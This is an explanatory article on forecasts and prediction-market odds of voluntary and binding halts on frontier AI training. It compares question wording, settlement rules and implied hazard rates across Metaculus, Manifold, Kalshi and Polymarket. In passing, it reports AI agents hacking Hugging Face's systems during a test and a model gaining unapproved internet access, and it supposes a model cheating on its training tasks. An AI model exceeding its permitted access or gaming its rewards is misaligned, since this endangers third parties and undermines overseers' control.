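# Forecasts and prediction-market odds of a halt on frontier AI training

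## What a forecast of a training halt is and how to read one

A forecast of a training halt is a probability that a company, a government or a group of states will stop training the most capable AI models before a given date. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause. The question stayed mostly hypothetical until the second half of 2026, when OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) each stopped or postponed part of their training on safety grounds. A reader may now see a 13% chance of "a pause" quoted a few weeks before a headline announces one. The two do not necessarily conflict, because people use the word for quite different events.

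### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Frontier training means the training runs that produce the most capable models of their time. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, when a model learns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. A company can stop one stage and continue the other, and the 2026 announcements concerned opposite ends of the process.

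In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in RL training on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Pausing RL is consistent with OpenAI's own account of the risks, which counts frontier RL runs among its riskiest work because they can combine a capable model with tools and network access.

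Anthropic, by contrast, delayed pretraining. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Research and development continued on a smaller scale, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. A pretraining delay holds back the next model, unlike an RL pause, which holds back one that already exists. Amodei also announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. UNN calls that a pause too, though it restricts what staff do with a finished model and need not interrupt any training run.

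### Five levels of halt

It helps to sort halts by who stops and how much.

1. One company stops some of its training. OpenAI's RL pause of August 2026 is an example; Anthropic also halted some RL for a time, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported.
2. One company stops all its largest runs. OpenAI came near this in September 2026, when it paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, an episode that The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes.
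3. The leading companies stop together. This remains a wish: Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, covered a request for Washington's help with a plan to slow down.
4. A national government bars training above a threshold. Amodei has proposed a conditional version, which would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.
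5. Several states do so by binding agreement. Here an invented case has to serve: a treaty under which the United States and China both outlaw runs above a fixed amount of computing power.

Levels 1 to 3 are voluntary pauses that companies choose to start and can decide to end. Levels 4 and 5 are binding halts, imposed by law or treaty and enforced.

Real events do not always fit one level. When OpenAI ended its September stop, it said that it had resumed RL training and internal inference (the running of trained models) on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the statement. OpenAI did not mention pretraining in the statement. If pretraining continued throughout, the episode was a broad case of level 1 and never reached level 2. The August stop lasted two weeks or rather longer, depending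 on what one counts. After the two weeks, smaller-scale training went ahead, but OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Support for one level does not imply support for a general stop. In the essay where he asks for capability thresholds, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as Ortutay reports.

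### Where the odds come from

Metaculus is a website that polls forecasters. Each participant enters a probability and can revise it until the question closes. The site combines the entries into a community prediction, which it describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Participants do not stake money, but they earn scores for accuracy that build into a track record over many questions. Metaculus insists that it is not a prediction market. Its figure summarizes probabilities that people entered directly, whereas on a market the reader has to infer a probability from what traders will pay.

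Traders on Manifold bet with mana, a play currency they cannot convert into cash, and new users receive 1,000 mana free, according to Manifold's guide. Anyone can write a question there, so Manifold has markets on halts that no cash exchange would list. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket stake real money.

Researchers also recruit panels for particular studies, made up of experts in a subject or superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). They ask the panel a fixed set of questions and publish the answers, often as a median. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) cites the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments and the political scientist Philip Tetlock's superforecasting studies as early work of this general kind. A panel can answer questions that would make poor bets, such as one about a treaty decades away, and its members can explain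 their reasoning at length. But its answers are not updated after the study ends, so a panel that finished in the spring of 2026 could not react to anything OpenAI or Anthropic did that summer.

### How 13 cents becomes 13%

Kalshi runs a contract on whether any of four AI companies will pause research or training for safety reasons before 2027. On 8 June 2026, Solflare's third-party listing, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, showed 13%. A trader who buys a Yes share at 13 cents receives $1 if the contract resolves Yes, a gain of 87 cents, and loses the 13 cents if it resolves No.

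Suppose a Yes share costs 13 cents and a trader thinks the true chance of a halt is 20%. Her expected profit is 0.20 × 87 − 0.80 × 13, or 7 cents a share, so she buys, which tends to push the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would rather buy No at 87 cents. By that estimate, No has a 95% chance of paying $1, for an expected profit of 8 cents, and buying it pushes the price of Yes down. Only a person who believes the chance is exactly 13% expects to gain nothing on either side. This is why people conventionally read the price as the probability. That is good enough for a first look, although fees, thin trading and money tied up until the deadline can all make the price differ from the probability.

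The displayed figure may not be a price at which anyone can trade. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If the highest offer to buy is 34 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 40, the site shows 37%, but a buyer pays 40 cents. When the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site shows the last traded price instead, which may be old.

Kalshi's prices cannot distinguish a 0.2% chance from a 0.8% chance, because its contract terms, *AIPAUSE*, set the smallest price step at one cent. Metaculus publishes figures of a tenth of a percent.

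Trading volume also matters. An undated copy of the contract's market page, Kalshi (2024), shows $27,258 in total trading, while the Asterisk essay gives a median of $82,000 for Kalshi and Polymarket markets on risks such as wars and bank failures. The essay also finds that, among markets lasting 90 days or more, those with heavier trading tended to be more accurate. This contract lasts that long, so its 13% deserves less trust than the same figure on a heavily traded market.

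### Resolution criteria and settlement

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a question ends as Yes or No. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract, and they override the background text and anything a reader assumes from the headline. Polymarket's *Resolution* similarly advises traders that the title describes the question but the rules determine how it ends.

The title of a halt contract can differ widely from its rules. The Kalshi contract covers a safety pause by xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind in the development or training of "any model", or in any other AI research. On a plain reading, a level 1 stop is enough to resolve it to yes. Someone who takes the 13% as the odds of an industry-wide halt has badly misread it, however carefully they interpret the price.

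Settlement is the platform's ruling on the outcome and, on a market, the payout that follows. The procedures differ a good deal:

- On Kalshi, the contract expires early if the event happens, and Kalshi settles it no later than the following day unless the outcome is under review.
- On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to challenge it. Repeated challenges lead to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency token. By Polymarket's estimate an undisputed ruling takes about two hours and a disputed one four to six days.
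- On Manifold, the person who wrote the question decides, though Manifold's moderators can overturn the decision in exceptional cases.
- On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve a question. Besides Yes and No they can declare it Ambiguous, when the facts are unclear, or annul it, when the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. Metaculus scores nobody in either case.

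A forecast of a training halt is therefore a forecast of how the question will be ruled on. The ruling usually matches what happened, but it might not if a company partially pauses training and describes the pause in its own terms.

### Taking the deadline out of the number

A 5% chance of a halt within three months implies a much higher risk per year than a 5% chance within ten years. Forecasts over different periods can be compared using the hazard rate, h, which is the chance per year that a halt happens, given that it has not happened yet.

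Let p be the forecast probability and T the time left until the deadline, in years. Divide T into n short slices. If the hazard is constant, the chance of a halt in any one slice is about hT/n, and the chance of getting through all of them without a halt is (1 − hT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter this approaches e^(−hT). The chance of no halt is also 1 − p, so

1 − p = e^(−hT), and therefore h = −ln(1 − p) / T.

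For small probabilities the result is close to p divided by T, which is a handy check.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), which opened in March 2024, shows why the conversion is useful. The question resolves as Yes if one of the three companies announces before 2026 that it is pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. Metaculus gave this a 4% chance on 13 January 2025 and 2.5% on 30 June, which makes it look as if forecasters had grown more doubtful.

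In January 353 days remained, so T = 353/365 = 0.967. Since −ln(0.96) = 0.0408, the hazard was 0.0408/0.967, or 4.2% a year. At the end of June 185 days remained, so T was 0.507. Since −ln(0.975) = 0.0253, the hazard was 5.0% a year. The headline probability fell from 4% to 2.5% because less time remained, even though the hazard rose. If forecasters had kept the hazard at 4.2%, their June probability would have been 2.1%.

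Adding a reading from October 2024, when Metaculus showed 5%, and one from November 2025 gives a longer run:

| Date | Community prediction | Forecasters | Days left | Implied hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2024 | 5% | 82 | 438 | 4.3% |
| 13 January 2025 | 4% | 81 | 353 | 4.2% |
| 30 June 2025 | 2.5% | 85 | 185 | 5.0% |
| 2 November 2025 | 0.1% | 133 | 60 | 0.6% |

The headline probability halved between the first reading and the third, while the hazard barely moved. The hazard's rise from 4.2% to 5.0% is too small to mean much, because Metaculus gave a range of 1% to 5% beside the June figure, which corresponds to hazards from 2% to 10% a year. Some forecasters may also have left old numbers in place, and an unchanged probability implies a higher hazard each day as T shrinks. In November, with 60 days to go, a steady 5.0% hazard would still have given 0.8%, but Metaculus'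 *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), a related question whose page lists this one, shows 0.1%. That drop reflects a change in forecasters' opinion as well as the shorter time left.

The same conversion helps compare forecasts across platforms. Manifold's play-money market *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* resolves however Metaculus does, so it has the same rules and deadline. It stood at 12% on 24 May 2025, with 222 days left, which is a hazard of 21% a year. That is about four times the Metaculus figure from five weeks later, and neither the deadline nor the definition can explain the gap. Kalshi's 13% in June 2026, with 207 days left, converts to roughly 25% a year. Its similarity to Manifold's rate doesn't show that the two groups of traders agreed, because Kalshi's were betting a year later on a condition that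 was far easier to meet, and the formula doesn't correct for either difference.

It also assumes that the hazard stays constant until the deadline, which is least plausible for short contracts that traders open in response to news. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket advertised in a post a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reproduced the post without the size of the market. With 21 days left, the 40% converts to a hazard of about 8.9 a year, or 890%. A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, but if this one held for twelve months, the chance of a pause would be more than 99.9%. The 40% price covered only three weeks, so for a contract that short it is safer to quote the 40% with its deadline and leave the hazard out.

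## Odds of a binding national or international halt

The treaty in the level 5 example above was invented, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, have proposed a real one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training until development can go ahead without a risk of catastrophe.

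Forecasters have estimated the odds of agreements of this kind and of national laws that might limit training. Only a handful of forecasting questions cover these outcomes, most have few participants, and several could resolve to Yes without any training run stopping.

### An international moratorium

The closest match to a level 5 halt is Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The deadline is the end of 2033, and the price on 25 March 2026 was 23%. For a Yes, an international agreement or a coordinated set of national policies has to meet four conditions:

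1. It halts or bans the training of frontier systems beyond a defined capability threshold, or it sets strict limits on computing power or capability that are clearly meant to prevent AGI. The restriction must be binding or enforced.
2. It covers frontier systems in general. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not do.
3. Either the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all adopt it, or a smaller group of major powers adopts it and commits itself to enforcing it on everyone else. That commitment has to combine pressure such as sanctions with credible threats to go further, possibly by cyberattack or military force.
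4. It comes with real means of enforcement, such as chip controls, inspections or penalties.

Voluntary guidelines and symbolic declarations fail. If it is unclear whether the parties mean to enforce the deal, the market defaults to No.

The third condition could exclude a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose. If the United States and China signed it while the European Union and the United Kingdom stayed out, it would count only if the two signatories committed themselves to coercing the countries outside it. The market might therefore resolve to No even if American and Chinese companies stopped all their largest runs under a binding treaty. The rules on timing are looser. They require adoption before 2034 but set no minimum length, so a moratorium adopted in December 2033 would count before it had affected any company.

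The 23% comes from trades by nine people totaling 3,300 mana, little more than the free balances of three new accounts. Kendiukhov, who created the market, warns in *AI Doom Markets* that many of the markets he lists there are illiquid, meaning that few people trade them and a small bet can move the price. He lists only one deadline for the moratorium. His markets for 2030 and 2035 are about a military operation to slow AI development, which would be neither a law nor a treaty.

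A Manifold question with an earlier date, on whether an international pause on large training runs will be in effect on 1 January 2028, stood at 5% on 23 February 2025. The price comes from a list of related questions that didn't include rules or trader counts. The condition is stricter than a pause happening before that date, since a pause that ran from March to October 2027 would not count. The same list showed a 1% chance of a global pause through government regulation "by 2025", an ambiguous deadline.

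The newest treaty question with market odds is an option within Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*. It asks whether at least the United States and China will sign an agreement before 2027 that restricts frontier AI research to reduce the risk of extinction. The option stood at 6% on 10 March 2026, when the market had ten traders across its five options. An AI program manages the market and rewrites the wording when users ask it to. In one reply, it wrote that any two signatories from a list of eight powers that includes France and Germany would suffice, then changed the option's title to require the United States and China. It also wrote that the agreement's text must give extinction as the reason, so the option could still resolve to No if the two governments imposed the same limits in the name of national security.

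### Treaties between the United States and China

Metaculus has run two groups of questions on a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". One, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, covers whether the United States and China will have signed such a treaty before certain years. The other, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, covers whether they will be party to one. The forecasts differ widely.

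| Year | Signed (22 January 2025, 19 forecasters) | Party to (8 October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1% | 1% |
| 2030 | 35% | 20% |
| 2035 | 59% | 30% |
| 2040 | 71% | 37% |

These numbers are most likely the Metaculus community predictions. They appeared where visitors enter their own forecasts, under headings such as "My Prediction", but someone who visits without an account has no forecast to show.

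Part of the gap may reflect the legal difference between signing a treaty and ratifying it. A country that signs a treaty but never ratifies it does not become a party. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. If forecasters expected about half of the treaties that the two countries sign to remain unratified, the two columns would be largely consistent.

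But the forecasters may not have reasoned like that. The two sets of forecasts were made more than three months apart, and a few people can greatly change a small group's median. If five forecasters say 10%, 15%, 20%, 35% and 50%, their median is 20%. If two more then say 40% and 60%, the median rises to 35% without any of the first five changing their forecast. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which can increase the effect of newcomers. With 19 forecasters in one group and an unknown number in the other, it is unclear whether the difference reflects a considered view about ratification or just who happened to answer, so the 35% is best quoted alongside the 20%.

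The two numbers give at most a ceiling on the chance that the United States and China halt training by treaty, because a treaty under which the two governments only monitored each other's largest runs would also resolve both groups to Yes.

Metaculus also asked 11 forecasters for two conditional forecasts of a "US-China AI Treaty". They gave it a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did neither. The ban or sale went ahead, so Metaculus resolved the 1% forecast as No and annulled the 5% forecast, which does not apply today because its condition was not met.

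### A deliberate slowdown by any means

The Manifold question *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* does not require a law or treaty. It resolves as Yes if people take significant action to hold AI back and capabilities then stay flat worldwide for at least 12 months, beginning before 2031. Government policy, coordination among the main developers, and the destruction of equipment, legal or illegal, all count. The market probability was 24% on 13 September 2025, with 54 traders, the most on any of these global questions.

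The market's creator, a user called Duncan, has ruled on some borderline cases in the comments. A slowdown confined to one country would not count, but an American policy that caused a global plateau would. If an AI system caused the winter on its own initiative, the market would resolve No. Another user asked about a scenario in which China invaded Taiwan, partly to slow American technology, and the invasion wrecked the island's chip industry and stalled AI everywhere. Duncan replied that this could quite possibly count, but warned traders not to feel confident about how he would rule.

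The winter market's 24% therefore covers voluntary halts, sabotage and war as well as binding halts. It also depends on whether AI keeps improving, which doesn't affect how the moratorium market resolves. If the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom adopted an enforced moratorium in 2029 and AI kept improving anyway, the moratorium market would resolve to Yes and the winter market to No. So the two prices need not be close, though they happen to differ by only one point.

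In a third Manifold market, *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, 28 traders gave 17% to an "effective international moratorium" on 14 September 2025. This is the probability that a moratorium would be the main reason for humanity's survival, given that humanity survives and that AI development leads to catastrophe by default. If traders thought survival was 60% likely, for example, the chance of surviving mainly because of a moratorium would be 0.17 × 0.60, or about 10%. That excludes moratoriums that fail or play only a minor part, so the 17% is not an estimate of the chance that a moratorium happens.

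### Laws in the United States

The most precise question at level 4, Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training*, opened after the 2023 pause letter and covered commitments made by 1 January 2025. It drew 80 traders and resolved No.

An executive order, an act of Congress or a binding decision by a federal agency would have satisfied the rules if it defined a large training run numerically. The rules call the measure a moratorium, but a permit system with exemptions for the military would also have counted, and the federal government had only to commit to the measure, not enforce it. It made no such commitment. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of computing power, but it required companies to report runs above the threshold, not to stop them.

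The real-money markets have looser conditions. Polymarket and Kalshi each have a contract on whether a federal AI law will pass by the end of 2026, and a single qualifying provision is enough to resolve either one Yes. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* reprints Polymarket's rules, and Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* has Kalshi's.

| What the law does | Polymarket | Kalshi |
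|---|---|---|
| Forbids AI systems | Counts, for the creation or release of specific systems | Counts, for the creation of products that use large language models |
| Limits how developers train AI | Counts | Counts |
| Bars AI from certain uses | Counts | Counts |
| Requires human oversight | Counts | Does not count |
| Restricts foreign trade in AI products | Does not count | Counts, if aimed specifically at AI |

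These contracts measure the chance of almost any substantial AI law, because limits on training are only one of several measures that would qualify. Both sets of rules give an example of such a limit: cutting developers off from data they could previously use. A copyright law that kept newspaper articles out of training sets would therefore probably qualify, even if it stopped no training runs. A ban on customer-facing chatbots would also qualify.

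On 3 June 2026, ClearMarket showed Polymarket's contract at 9%, with $99,437 traded since it opened. The same day, ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* showed Kalshi's at 17%, with about $7,100 traded. If the two contracts had identical rules, a trader could have bought Yes on Polymarket for 9 cents and No on Kalshi for 83 cents, and collected $1 whatever Congress did. But the rules differ, so the trader would lose all 92 cents if Congress passed a law that satisfied only Kalshi's, such as a ban on exporting AI software to one named country. That risk may explain some of the gap. The gap may also have persisted because few people were watching, as Kalshi's traders had exchanged only $31 in the previous 24 hours.

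Polymarket's larger trading total gives little support to its 9% price, because most of the $99,437 changed hands earlier, at other prices. The contract stood at 28% on 14 May, with $98,173 traded, according to Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*. The price then fell 19 points in under three weeks, with only $1,264 of further trading. Orrery's *The market moved*, an alert from a site that tracks Polymarket, records a one-day drop of 7 points with $151.51 of trading.

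Both contracts had editions for 2025. Polymarket's attracted 499 traders and $110,000, according to Struct, another site that displays Polymarket's trading data. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records that it resolved No. Congress did pass a law about AI that year, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which ran its own question on federal AI legislation before 2026, reasoned that the act deals with the publication of content and does not directly regulate AI systems. Polymarket's No is consistent with that reading, so not just any law about AI satisfies the rules. Interest on Kalshi has since fallen. Its 2025 edition, *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?*, had taken in $60,589 by April 2025, more than eight times the 2026 edition's total in June.

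The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the prospects for a law, but the new members of Congress take office in January 2027, days after both contracts expire. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts the Democrats at 250 or more seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin expects that to be hard at today's level of concern, unless Congress weakens the bill.

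The wording of the two markets' rules could also matter if Congress overrode a veto. Kalshi's rules cover any bill that becomes law, but Polymarket's require one that is "signed into federal law", and a bill passed over a veto has no presidential signature.

The measures that Wiblin thinks might attract large majorities from both parties would mostly leave training alone. They include whistleblower protection, compulsory reports of AI incidents, and "kill switches" for AI systems. A law requiring kill switches might count on Polymarket as a form of human oversight. Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it pitched a draft bill to let the government block models that risk more than $1 billion in damage, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Pushes Draft AI Safety Bill That Would Let Government Block Models* (2026), which cites Politico. The bill comes nearer to level 4 than any other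 current proposal, but it is hard to say how a similar contract for 2027 would resolve if it passed. Polymarket's wording requires a law that forbids specific systems, and this bill would only empower officials to forbid them. No training would stop until officials used that power, and perhaps not even then, since a company might train a model that it could not release.

### A ban by any country

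Manifold's *Will a country ban advanced AI systems before 2027?* covers every government in the world. It requires a law that explicitly bans developing, deploying or using models comparable to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Licensing schemes and bans confined to one sector do not count. The price was 20% on 9 May 2026, after five traders had exchanged 132 mana. One trader assumed that a tiny island country would count, and nothing in the rules excludes one. A ban on using chatbots in a country with no AI companies could therefore resolve the question to Yes.

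The latest readings for the open and recent questions are below, with a mild event that could be enough for a Yes on each.

| Question | Deadline | Odds | Date of reading | Size | Mild event that could count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International moratorium (Manifold) | End of 2033 | 23% | 25 March 2026 | 9 traders, 3,300 mana | Powers adopt an enforceable moratorium that has yet to stop a run |
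| International pause in effect (Manifold) | On 1 January 2028 | 5% | 23 February 2025 | Not given | Rules not given |
| US–China agreement on frontier research (Manifold) | End of 2026 | 6% | 10 March 2026 | 10 traders on all options | A limit set above the size of current runs |
| US–China treaty, signed (Metaculus) | Before 2030 | 35% | 22 January 2025 | 19 forecasters | A signed treaty that only monitors development |
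| US–China treaty, party to (Metaculus) | 2030 | 20% | 8 October 2024 | Not given | A treaty in force that only monitors development |
| Deliberate AI winter (Manifold) | End of 2030 | 24% | 13 September 2025 | 54 traders | A year's plateau after voluntary pauses |
| US AI safety law (Polymarket) | End of 2026 | 9% | 3 June 2026 | $99,437 | A human-oversight requirement |
| US AI regulation law (Kalshi) | 1 January 2027 | 17% | 3 June 2026 | About $7,100 | An export restriction on AI software |
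| Any country bans advanced AI (Manifold) | End of 2026 | 20% | 9 May 2026 | 5 traders, 132 mana | A small state bans use |

### Markets that only look relevant

A search for "AI moratorium" turns up Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), which 19 forecasters put at 0.1%. That moratorium was a proposed ban on state AI laws, not a halt on training, and would have left AI companies with fewer legal restrictions. The Senate removed a ten-year version from the bill in July 2025, according to the State of AI Report. Markets on a data-center moratorium concern new construction, and companies could keep training in the data centers they already have.

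Metaculus also listed a question on whether a federal law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. The forecast stood at 35% in 2025. A required check might delay a model that failed it, but the question would resolve to Yes as soon as the requirement existed, even if every model passed.

Other markets cover restrictions on using models after they are trained. Manifold's *Will any country officially ban or heavily restrict the use of advanced*, which covers use and deployment, was at 32% with ten traders on 9 May 2026. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* was at 40% with five traders on 17 June. That market would resolve yes if a government ordered either company to narrow the group of people who can use a model, even if the company kept training its successor.

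Markets on AI diplomacy can also be mistaken for markets on a halt. Polymarket ran a contract on whether the Trump administration would announce a US–China "AI safety channel" by 22 May 2026. Struct lists seven traders and $72 of trading. Any formal line of communication about AI risk would have counted, so the contract could have resolved Yes without either country committing to limit anything.

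Finally, a price can be meaningless even when the question is the right one. One copy of Manifold's version of the Metaculus question on company pauses shows 50%, but it has no traders, and 50% is where a market starts before anyone trades. On 23 February 2025, Manifold had the same question at 4%, with 59 traders. The trader count on the platform's own page is worth checking before using any of these figures, and a "moratorium probability" that a vendor publishes without naming a contract should get no weight.

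## Odds that a company pauses its own training

Manifold copied that question from Metaculus, where it was the strictest of several forecasts about companies stopping their own work. The odds range from 0.1% to 40%, and much of the spread comes from wording. Some questions require a company to stop all its largest training runs, while at least one could resolve to Yes over a delayed product.

### All the largest runs

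Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) covers a level 2 halt, because it required one of the three companies to announce that it was "pausing all training runs above a certain size". Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training* reprints the rule that "The length of the pause does not matter", so an announced one-day pause would have qualified.

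The rules don't define "a certain size", which makes the condition a little easier to meet than it looks. Suppose a company has three training runs under way, using 1, 3 and 10 units of computing power. If it announces a pause on all runs above 5 units, it meets the condition as written by stopping only one run. But it has to describe the pause as covering everything above a given size. If it says only that it has postponed its biggest model, Metaculus' administrators have to decide whether that counts.

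The odds had fallen to 0.1% by November 2025. The deadline passed before any of the 2026 pauses, so the question is now mostly a record of how likely people thought a strict condition was to be met when no leading company had announced such a pause.

On Manifold, the latest reliably dated price is 4%, from 23 February 2025, when the market had 59 traders and about 14,000 mana. The 12% price dated 24 May 2025 must be older than the 4% one, because it comes with 57 traders and 9,225 mana, and neither total can fall over time. It dates from autumn 2024, since the related markets listed beside it include several that expire at the end of 2024 and one about OpenAI's o1 model, which came out that September.

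Correcting the start date from May to 20 October 2024 lowers the hazard implied by Manifold's 12% from 21% to about 11% a year. That is two and a half times the Metaculus rate on the same day, rather than four times. By February, Manifold's 4% implied a hazard of 4.8% a year, close to the 4.2% on Metaculus in January.

### Any pause at any of four companies

Kalshi's contract has a much lower threshold, requiring only that one of its four companies "pause any AI research training or development for safety reasons" before 1 January 2027. Kalshi checks the outcome against The New York Times. The phrase seems to lack a comma after "research", but the contract's full terms treat research, training and development as separate activities, so pausing one of them is enough.

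The latest price is still the 13% that Solflare showed in June 2026. Five days earlier, ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* was at 10%, with $4 of trading in the previous 24 hours. With so little trading, one small order could account for the whole three-point rise, so it is weak evidence that a pause has become more likely.

The amount traded in this market is uncertain. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* dates the $27,258 total on Kalshi's own page to 26 February 2026, 14 months after the contract opened. ClearMarket's total from more than three months later is only $5,019, although a running total cannot shrink. Kalshi may count every contract at its $1 face value, while ClearMarket counts what traders paid. The average price would then be at most 18 cents, which is believable for this contract. Neither site confirms this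 explanation, so it is safest to give both totals.

On 12 January, a trader called quinz complained on Kalshi's page that companies "routinely pause development and delay the release of models over safety concerns". If quinz is right, the contract, read literally, was nearly certain to resolve "yes" from the start. A price near 10% makes more sense if traders expected Kalshi to wait for The New York Times to report something recognizable as a safety pause. Longterm Wiki likewise calls it effectively a market on whether the newspaper will publish a certain kind of article. A company might stop a training run for two days over a safety worry without any reporter hearing of it.

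### "Any training" against "all training runs above a certain size"

Set side by side, the Metaculus and Kalshi rules differ at nearly every word.

| Part of the rule | Metaculus | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Who | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Those three and xAI |
| Does what | "announces" a pause | "pause" |
| How much | "all" | "any" |
| Of what | "training runs above a certain size" | "AI research training or development" |
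| Why | "citing safety reasons" | "for safety reasons" |
| Proof | The company's announcement | The New York Times |

The biggest difference between the two questions is that Kalshi's rule counts a safety pause of any training, while the Metaculus condition requires a pause of all runs above some size. A company might have two equally large pretraining runs and eight small RL runs. If it stops one RL run because the model has started to cheat on its tasks, it meets Kalshi's rule but not the Metaculus condition, since both large runs continue. Stopping one pretraining run wouldn't meet the Metaculus condition either, because the two are the same size and any threshold that includes one includes the other. Both questions would resolve Yes only if both pretraining runs stopped and the company said so.

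Kalshi and Metaculus also differ on what the company has to stop. Kalshi's "development" could cover a research project that involves no training run, such as work on a tool that lets models edit their own code. Stopping such a project would not count on Metaculus.

However, the words "announces" and "citing" make Metaculus's rule easier to satisfy. A company that is short of chips could qualify by announcing a safety pause, whatever its real motive, and the rule does not say that the runs must actually stop. Kalshi's wording requires an actual pause made for safety reasons. In practice, the newspaper would often have only the company's explanation to go on, so the two rules differ less than their wording suggests.

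Apart from such empty announcements, almost anything that satisfies the Metaculus rule also satisfies Kalshi's, so Kalshi's odds should be at least as high over the same period. Invented figures show how much higher they could be. Say each company has a 5% chance per year of pausing some training for safety, and one in five of those pauses extends to all its largest runs. If the companies decide independently, the chance that at least one of four pauses something, as under Kalshi's rule, is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. That is about six times the chance that at least one of three pauses all its largest runs, as under the Metaculus rule, which is 1 − 0.99³, or 3.0%.

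Companies do not decide independently, since one alarming incident can lead several of them to stop at once, and this lowers both results. If all of them always paused together, the odds would be 5% and 1%. The actual hazards were about 25% a year on Kalshi in June 2026 and 5% on Metaculus in June 2025. The difference in wording alone could produce this gap, but the year of news between the two readings may also have contributed.

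### OpenAI's research and large technology companies

The list of related markets from autumn 2024 also includes a Manifold question titled "Will OpenAI pause capabilities R&D voluntarily before 2027?", at 16%. The list gives no rules or trader count for it. Capabilities research aims to make models more able rather than safer, and "voluntarily" seems to exclude a pause that a government orders. The title doesn't specify how much of the research must stop, so one trader might count a single suspended project while another requires OpenAI to stop all its capabilities research. Stopping all of it would be a bigger halt than level 2, because the company would have to stop its experiments as well as its largest runs. The title also doesn't limit the question to pauses for safety, so a pause to save money might count. Spread over the time to the deadline, 16% comes to roughly 8% a year.

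Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development due* stood at 25% on 9 May 2026, after only three people had traded a total of 120 mana. It covers companies with a market capitalization above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. Before 1 January 2027, one of them must announce "a pause or meaningful limitation on AI development activities", give safety as the primary reason, and take concrete action, such as halting the training of specific models, delaying product releases or cutting the AI research budget. A promise to "prioritize safety" does not count.

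Counting a delayed product makes this the loosest condition. If a phone maker held back a voice assistant for a month because it gave children dangerous advice, the question could resolve to Yes even if every frontier training run in the world continued. The size test is also awkward to apply to a private company, which has no market capitalization in the ordinary sense, so Anthropic may have had to qualify on revenue before it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The test is simpler for DeepMind, because its parent company, Alphabet, is far above both limits.

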